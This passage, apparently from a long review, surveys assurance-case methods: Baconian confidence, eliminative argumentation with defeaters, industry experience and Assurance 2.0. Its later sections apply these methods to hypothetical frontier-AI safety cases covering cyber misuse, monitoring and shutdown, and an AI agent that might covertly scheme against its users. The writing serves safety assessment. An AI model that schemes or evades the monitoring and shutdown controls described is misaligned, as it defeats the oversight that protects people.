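The 2012 report compares the two measures on a program with four blocks of code. Suppose each block has a 0.001 chance of containing an error so bad that the block fails every time it runs. Before any testing, the chance that the program has no such error is 0.999 to the power of 4, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it to 0.999. The same test raises Baconian confidence from 0|4 to 3|4. The authors prefer the Baconian measure because it shows more clearly what the test achieved.

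### The keypad example

In a short 2013 paper, *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to a medical device whose users enter settings on a keypad. They draw a confidence map, a diagram of the claims, evidence and inference rules, with the doubts about each. Engineers look for rebutting defeaters of claims, undermining defeaters of evidence and undercutting defeaters of inference rules.

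The top claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. It has three rebutting defeaters: users may press two keys at once, different users may read the markings differently, or one press may register twice. The inference rule is that if the designers have dealt with all the identified design errors, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the design. Its undercutting defeater is that they may not have identified every error.

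The authors then develop the second of these doubts, which challenges the claim "keypad markings are unambiguous". Experts might find an ambiguity when they review the design, or logs might show that users had misread a key. The engineers have a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, but both kinds of evidence raise further doubts:

| Evidence | Doubt | Kind of defeater | Status |
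|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Removed |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Removed |
| User logs | There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The users were atypical | Undercutting | Remains |
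| User logs | The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | Remains |

Confidence in the claim is therefore 4|6. The two broader doubts, about what a review or the logs might reveal, do not count separately because these six have replaced them.

Refinement could go on forever, since people can question any answer, but in practice the engineers stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible. For example, they answer the doubt about the review process by claiming that the review followed accepted practice for its kind, and they see no reason to question that claim. The map marks where they made this judgement, so a reviewer can disagree with it.

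### The burden of proof

In the keypad example, nobody has evidence that the users were atypical. In Pollock's theory, a defeater has no effect unless an argument supports it, so the inference from the logs would stand. OSCAR might have added the question about the users to those it was working on, but would have kept the conclusion in the meantime. On a confidence map, however, the mere possibility that the users were atypical lowers confidence until someone shows that they were typical.

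Default logic makes the difference easy to see. Reiter would put the assumption about users in the justification of a default:

- logs show no errors : users were typical / markings are unambiguous

The reasoner may then assume that the users were typical unless there is information to the contrary. Eliminative induction in effect moves this condition to the left of the colon, where the engineers have to establish it. The step would be deductive if they did this with every exception, but it remains defeasible because they can never be sure they have listed them all.

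The stricter burden suits safety work. Someone who misjudges the colour of a wall can change their mind later with little harm done, but a faulty medical device may injure a patient before anyone discovers the defeater. But the stricter burden also lets anyone lower confidence just by thinking of a doubt. The only protection against frivolous doubts is the requirement that doubts be credible, and the authors leave credibility to judgement.

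The method also has its own form of reinstatement. The design review does not remove the doubt about ambiguous markings if the reviewed design is not the current one. Showing that it is current restores the review's force. Doubts on the map branch downward and do not loop back, so the problems that cycles cause for Pollock and Dung do not arise. The authors also do not weigh a confirmed failure against the evidence of success. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, they write, the engineers must either fix it or narrow the claim, for instance by telling users not to operate it below freezing. This explains how the authors could manage without a defeasible logic.

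### What the count is worth

The simplest objection is that doubts are not equally important. Goodenough and colleagues conceded in 2012 that Harry is more likely to have had foreign parents than to have renounced his citizenship, and that the number should reflect such differences, but they left this for later work.

The count also depends on how the engineers structure the argument. The program with four blocks has only two paths, and the single test covers one. If the engineers argue path by path, their confidence is 1|2 instead of 3|4, although the program and the test are the same. The authors therefore warn against comparing the scores of different arguments.

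A more serious problem is that people can improve the score by searching less thoroughly for doubts. If the keypad engineers had never thought of checking the logs, they would have had only the two doubts about the review. They would have removed both and scored 2|2, which counts as total confidence under this method. The extra evidence from the logs lowered the score to 4|6.

Goodenough and colleagues reply that the denominator is "not so interesting", and that what matters is which doubts remain. This answers the first two objections well. A reviewer can judge how much atypical users matter, and the program has one untested part whether the score is 3|4 or 1|2. The reply only partly answers the third objection, because a doubt nobody thought of is not among those that remain. The map includes the general doubt that the list is incomplete, but the engineers have to answer it by defending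 how they searched.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) found similar weaknesses in other measures. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviewed twelve techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of representing belief and uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway found cases in which nine of the techniques gave implausible results. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example from which to build such a case. They found no strong evidence that any of the twelve was trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. The review did not cover Baconian counting, so it is not direct evidence against that measure, which Graydon (2016) dealt with separately in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*.

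Two of the review's counterexamples can still serve as tests. One technique averages the support for the claims that engineers have dealt with each hazard. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards, where the evidence is good for 20 and strongly negative for one. Overall support is still 0.765, which is high enough to accept the argument under this technique. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it. They report that support fell to 0.079, but this figure seems to come from dividing by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives about 0.56, which is still a large drop for a change in how the hazards are grouped.

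A Baconian score does no better. With one doubt per hazard, a score of 20|21 (20 of 21 doubts removed) looks reassuring despite the unresolved hazard, and the merger changes the score to 2|3. The list of remaining doubts passes both tests because it contains the same unresolved hazard before and after the merger.

By 2023, two of the method's inventors were using a version that does not count doubts. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) write of "resolving" doubts, meaning reducing them to an acceptable level, because engineers often cannot eliminate them completely. Their inference rules specify whether a combination of evidence provides low, moderate or high confidence. For a sorting routine, code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a formal proof raises that confidence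 to high.

They also applied the approach to part of a safety argument for an air traffic control system. One claim was that the system promptly detects when two aircraft are using the same identification code. The evidence included simulations, but no available analysis showed that these covered the known hazardous scenarios. They therefore had low confidence in the breadth of the simulations and concluded that they could not resolve the doubt about duplicate codes with high confidence. This version takes account of how much each piece of evidence matters, but it relies on engineers to judge that.

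In the doctoral dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) argues that quantitative methods still fail to account for defeaters. Diemert proposes Certus, a language in which engineers express belief in phrases such as "very high" and software works out the effect on the whole argument, including its defeaters.

### Experience in industry

The best-documented industrial use comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared six assurance cases for the system between 2010 and 2016. Each had two versions, a conventional diagram for the auditors and a Bayesian network for the company's safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company added the three kinds of defeater to the conventional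 diagram and dropped the Bayesian network.

The new approach uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed some immediately and sent the certification body thirteen formal requests for permission to fix the others over time.

One problem involved a rule that programmers must publish the results of static analysis, an automatic check of source code, whenever they submitted a change for review. For years the safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both the programmers and a sample of reviews indicated that they did. In 2018 the engineers asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when someone hadn't. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent a change back for correction, the programmer did not always publish new results with the next version. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed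 serious enough to report. By asking similar questions, the engineers also learned that the company sometimes sent customers its list of safety-related bugs late, and that the faults its testers injected did not truly represent random errors in the field.

Hobbs attributes the improvement to the change of question. When people are asked to show that a system is safe, confirmation bias tends to make them look for evidence that it is. Diemert and colleagues cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flights was safe. Asking for doubts makes the same bias useful, because people then look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

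This is the company's own account, and it has no comparison group. Hobbs counted the problems found and the requests sent to the certification body, and he reports that preparing one case instead of two saved a significant amount of work. He did not measure how many of the problems another careful audit would have found, or whether the product failed less often afterwards. He acknowledges that audits could have found all the examples he describes, although six earlier rounds had not. QNX used no confidence scores in the new case, so its experience supports searching for defeaters but provides no evidence about Baconian counting.

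### Finding and recording doubts

Since the method depends on people thinking of the right doubts, researchers have tried using language models to help. In 2024 Torin Viger and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for an adaptive cruise control system and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from damage. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner reanalysed the results in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). They give the total number of defeaters as 171 in one place and 172 in another, and their figures for the two systems, 75 and 97, add up to 172.

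In one defeater, GPT-4 pointed out that the CERN argument relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. Two reviewers marked each defeater from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. A 2 meant the defeater was specific and reasonable on that point. The marks therefore measure how well GPT-4 stated a doubt, not whether the doubt exposed a real weakness in the system.

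The two reviewers gave high marks, but often to different defeaters. For cruise control, one gave the "why" part a 2 in 55 of the 75 cases and the other did so in 50. They agreed on 42 cases, or 56 percent, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Across the two systems and three points, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the marking. They trained classifiers on the text of each defeater and its position in the argument, mainly using defeaters that the reviewers had marked alike. They tested the classifiers on 92 others, most of which the reviewers had marked differently. For the "what" and "why" marks, they report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). They seem to have counted a match with either reviewer as correct. When the same model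 was compared with one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69, and its kappa values for those marks ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

Even the 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier gave a 2 in 169 of its 184 "what" and "why" marks. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for these points in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, one of them had given a 2, and a program that always answered 2 would have matched that reviewer. The classifier cannot yet replace a human reviewer, and because the reviewers agreed so little, it is unclear what it should be learning.

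Engineers also need to record doubts so that others can check them later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for good records. Its proposed card has sections for what the doubt challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the engineers have responded. The card also records whether the doubt is still open and what risk remains after any remedy.

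The main example is a drone that has to detect other aircraft. One assumption in the safety argument was that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The proposed remedy is also not available on every airframe, a limitation that appears on the card but not in the original one-line defeater.

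Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on this drone and on a molecular device made of DNA, and published twelve more cards drawn from seven safety-critical systems. They have not yet tested whether cards help engineers or auditors in practice. They found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists minor doubts it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. A card can help an auditor check why a team dismissed a doubt, but the auditor has to search separately for doubts the team left out.

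## Assurance 2.0 and its use on frontier AI

Goodenough and colleagues accepted that the steps of a safety argument remain defeasible, because nobody can list every exception. Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International propose a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Every reasoning step above the evidence should be deductive, and any condition that could undo the step has to appear in the argument as a separate claim.

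### Deductive steps and indefeasible confidence

An Assurance 2.0 argument is a tree. The top claim rests on subclaims, these rest on further subclaims, and the lowest ones rest on evidence. A step can also have a side claim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims are enough. The step is deductive if:

- (side claim and subclaim 1 and … and subclaim n) implies the parent claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example about an AI model that attackers might use for hacking. The parent claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. It has three subclaims:

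1. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

These limits add up to seven days, but the parent claim does not follow from them alone, because time could pass between the stages. Adding the side claim that each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends makes the step deductive.

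*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains why subclaims should imply the parent claim. If they only "strongly suggest" it, some information is missing from the argument, and the engineers presumably don't know what it is, so a defeater can go unnoticed. Once the argument includes the words "without delay", for example, a reviewer can ask what happens if the safety team finishes its revision on a Friday night.

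Deduction cannot take an engineer from a test result to a claim about the world, so at the lowest steps of the argument engineers have to weigh the evidence, for instance by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and the claim is that it cannot hack. If an incapable model would fail 99 percent of the time and a capable one 33 percent, the result favours the claim by 3 to 1. If the test is so hard that a capable model would fail 90 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and the result is very weak evidence. When the evidence has enough weight, the engineers treat the claim as true and deduce from there. Barrett and colleagues note that the method sets no threshold for how much weight is enough.

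A finished assurance case should justify indefeasible confidence. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) define this as support so strong, and doubts so thoroughly answered, that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to deploy. They use this standard to decide when to stop work on a case. It is stricter than Pollock's warrant, which makes no allowance for new information.

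Some doubts always remain. Engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good reason to think that two is enough, but three might still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby let them accept such a residual risk if they assess its likelihood and consequences and record the decision. People must still judge whether the rest of the case is indefeasible, and their judgement may depend, for example, on a search for hazards that nobody can prove complete.

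### Marking a case as open

Bloomfield and colleagues considered nonmonotonic logic and decided against it. They write that such logics work out what to conclude when premises conflict or have exceptions, as with birds and penguins. In their view, engineers who find a real conflict in a safety case should repair the argument, and perhaps the system, rather than calculate which side wins. A defeater therefore only marks part of the case as open until someone deals with it. ASPIC+ can disregard the driver's report of a failed signal because of its low rank. In Assurance 2.0, the same report would keep the claim about the signal open until the engineers had investigated it.

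Claims can have three values: true, false and unsupported. The main rules are:

- A justified assumption is true. Any other claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim about what the evidence means is true if the evidence weighs strongly for it, false if the evidence weighs strongly against it, and otherwise unsupported.
- A parent claim is true if its side claim and all its subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
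- An ordinary defeater, which the authors call exploratory, has no effect if it is false. If it is true or unsupported, the claim it attacks becomes unsupported.
- An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it attacks. If it is true the claim is false, if it is false the claim is true, and if it is unsupported so is the claim.

An uninvestigated doubt is an unsupported defeater, so raising it opens the claim it attacks and every claim above that one.

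A parent claim can be true even if one of its subclaims is false. In the cyber example, the first subclaim is false if monitoring takes two days to detect an attack. But if the revision then takes three days and the shutdown takes one, the model is offline after six days and the parent claim is still true. Inferring that the parent is false because a subclaim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "A implies B" and "not A".

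Exact defeaters allow eliminative argumentation. To show that a new electric light works, an engineer can attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and then try to refute every reason why it might be, such as a bad bulb, switch or wire. These reasons are joined by "or", because any one of them would make the light faulty. Under the rules as printed, refuting every listed reason leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, because there might be a fault that nobody listed. If the list is complete, the engineer has to say so and restructure the argument with another exact defeater. Goodenough and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they added a general doubt about completeness to their maps.

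The rules are also stricter than Pollock's about reinstatement. In the swan example, Simon's remark about Herbert's incompetence would make Herbert's objection unsupported, but the objection would still keep the belief about swans open. The engineers would have to show that Herbert was wrong, or decide for themselves that his doubt was unwarranted. That seems right for safety work, because an objection can be correct even if the person who raised it is unreliable.

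Despite their objection to nonmonotonic logic, Bloomfield and colleagues translated their rules into answer set programming, which is a nonmonotonic language. It has two kinds of negation. Strict negation means that something has been proved false, while weak negation means only that nobody has proved it true. A rule that relies on weak negation can lose its conclusion when a new fact arrives. The translated rule for an ordinary step is:

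- parent claim, if the subclaims and side claim are true and the defeater is strictly false.

With weak negation, the claim would stand until someone proved the defeater, much as in Reiter's default logic. With strict negation, it stands only once someone has disproved the defeater, so the burden of proof falls where it does in eliminative argumentation. All the printed rules use strict negation, so adding facts to a fixed set of them never removes a conclusion. Conclusions disappear when an engineer edits the argument by attaching a defeater, which adds a condition to a rule. The authors' choice of language therefore does not contradict their position.

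One presumption in the method does look like a default. Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, assumes that the written justification for each step is sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. A case can therefore appear closed whether reviewers have examined it thoroughly or hardly at all.

Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety arguments, has a "dialectic extension" that handles challenges less formally than Assurance 2.0 does. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, a challenge is a special arrow that can point at a claim or at the link between two claims, and a large X marks whatever has been refuted. There is no third value for claims that are merely in doubt. Experts decide how far the effects of a challenge spread, and they are usually expected to restructure the argument at that point. As in Assurance 2.0, a challenge should lead to a repair, but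 the extension uses neither deductive steps nor fixed rules.

### The cyber-misuse case

The seven-day claim is part of a larger argument, which Barrett and colleagues adapted from a template by Goemans and colleagues. The argument's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two subclaims are that the model gives no uplift (added capability) to attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The seven-day claim helps support the second subclaim, together with a claim that a novel attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm within seven days.

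Suppose the developer has tested its emergency shutdown successfully, and a side claim says the test was realistic. A reviewer attaches a defeater saying that in a real emergency, commercial pressure could stop managers from following the procedure. The side claim becomes unsupported, and then the claims about the one-day shutdown, the seven-day limit and novel attacks, and finally the top claim, become unsupported too. The subclaim about conventional attacks is unaffected, but it cannot support the top claim on its own.

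If the reviewer is right, the developer has to change something, and Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The engineers could then attach an exact defeater to the reviewer's doubt, claiming that commercial pressure can no longer stop a shutdown. If the evidence for that claim is good enough, the doubt is false and the top claim is supported again, provided that the rest of the case holds.

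A doubt that is harder to remove is that monitoring may not detect every new type of attack within a day, since ordinary hackers' novel attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues think this defeater would quite likely be sustained. The developer could try to accept the remaining doubt as a residual risk, but that requires estimating the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Goemans and colleagues had proposed monitoring because nobody could test for such attacks in advance.

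Barrett and colleagues also calculated how sure the engineers would have to be of each part. The seven-day claim depends on seven components: three judgements about evidence, a side claim for each of them, and the side claim that there are no delays. Suppose that the engineers want 95 percent confidence in the seven-day claim and are equally confident, at level p, in each component. If the components are independent, they can multiply:

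- p^7 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

The sum of doubts adds up the chances that each component is wrong:

- 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts both require about 99.3 percent confidence in every component. The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts is valid without it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Subtracting that sum from 1 therefore gives a safe lower limit on confidence, though the limit is sometimes too low to be useful. With illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.17, while the doubts add up to 1.5 and leave a confidence of zero.

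Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 percent confidence in predictions about how attackers and managers will behave, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components. However, a more thorough argument can get a lower total, because each uncertain claim that engineers add reduces it, even if the claim only spells out something they had previously taken for granted. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, which Barrett and colleagues call ad hoc. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that two different lines of argument support the same claim.

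Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid the failures that the NASA review found in other techniques, because they calculate probabilities conservatively and only for arguments they have already judged sound. Even so, they recommend using the results mainly to compare versions of a case and decide where to put more work. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose a different calculation that divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Unlike a single probability, this distinguishes a claim with evidence against it from one with little evidence either way.

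Since every defeater has to be dealt with eventually, Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Engineers should start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes. They rank the rest by a score:

- score = (weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt proves correct, impact is the gain in confidence if it proves mistaken, and effort is the work needed to find out. All three run from 0 to 1. With hypothetical values and every weight set to 1, the doubt about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about the shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The engineers should therefore investigate the doubt about undetected attacks first. Impact barely affects these scores because its values are small. The paper advises teams to check how much the order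 depends on the weights. The formula also treats defeaters as independent, although one investigation may settle two of them.

Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing an expert. The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters each a 62 to 73 percent chance of being sustained, and ten repetitions produced similar answers. The researchers had first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found it better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. Agreement among copies of one model shows consistency, but nobody yet knows whether the estimates for the defeaters are right.

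### A trial at a fictional robotics company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a longer exercise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In it, a hypothetical company whose robots work alongside people wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main worry is scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues aims that its users do not share. The top claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million.

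The team began with Google DeepMind's safety case for using the model inside Google. It contained a warrant, or side claim, that oversight which works on human employees would work equally well on an AI. The team withdrew this warrant because AI agents work faster and produce far more than people, and because nobody had stated the assumption in a falsifiable form. They replaced it with a claim that tests could show to be false, and kept the old one on record so that readers could see the change.

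They then listed 18 defeaters in a table, with the part of the case each one attacks, its status and its severity. The withdrawn warrant had dealt with one, but the other 17 were still unresolved to some degree. Some look fixable. For example, the case used the term "basic situational awareness" so loosely that someone could design a test to get the answer they wanted. Another defeater is that nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything.

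The team rated one of the defeaters as highly severe and judged that more evidence or better arguments could not settle it. The doubt is that engineers may not have identified all residual risks, as a side claim states, because working with the agent for a long time may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. Engineers could weaken the side claim to cover only foreseeable risks, but then the top claim would no longer follow deductively. They could accept the doubt as a residual risk, but it is hard to see how they would show that an unforeseeable risk is tolerable. The requirement for deductive steps exposes this problem, but the method provides no way to solve it.

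During the exercise, the team's decision changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the further controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The exercise was a modest test of the method because the company was fictional, much of the evidence did not exist yet, and the case was too immature for the team to calculate any confidence in it.

### The dispute over frontier safety cases

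Specialists in conventional safety engineering have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most frontier cases justify a finished model at deployment. In other industries, engineers build the case throughout a system's life, from the first design decisions to its retirement. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of many such decisions, not just because the aircraft did not crash in tests. They also criticise the cyber template for offering no argument to connect its evidence to its claim about novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues had already supplied such an argument in 2025, but it depended heavily on what the developer would do after deployment.

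Feakins and colleagues want better safety cases and think methods from older industries can provide them. Bloomfield and Rushby give a reason to be less hopeful. They write that an assurance case can only set out reasons for believing a system is safe, and that those reasons have to come from the system's design. It may be impossible to find such reasons after a machine learning system has been designed, because these systems lack the kind of structure that could provide them.

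In September 2026 OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration. Westover went further in November, objecting that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a dangerously capable model. The work described here gives little reason to disagree, since the cyber example is a hypothetical fragment and the robotics team did not reach a case for deployment.

An assurance case can be useful before it is compelling, because other people can inspect the doubts it records. Barrett and colleagues write of the robotics trial that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, and does not mean the case will fail. A reader who disagrees with the team can dispute a particular side claim or ask why a doubt has a low severity rating. If a developer says only that its experts consider a model safe enough, an outsider cannot tell which assumption to question.
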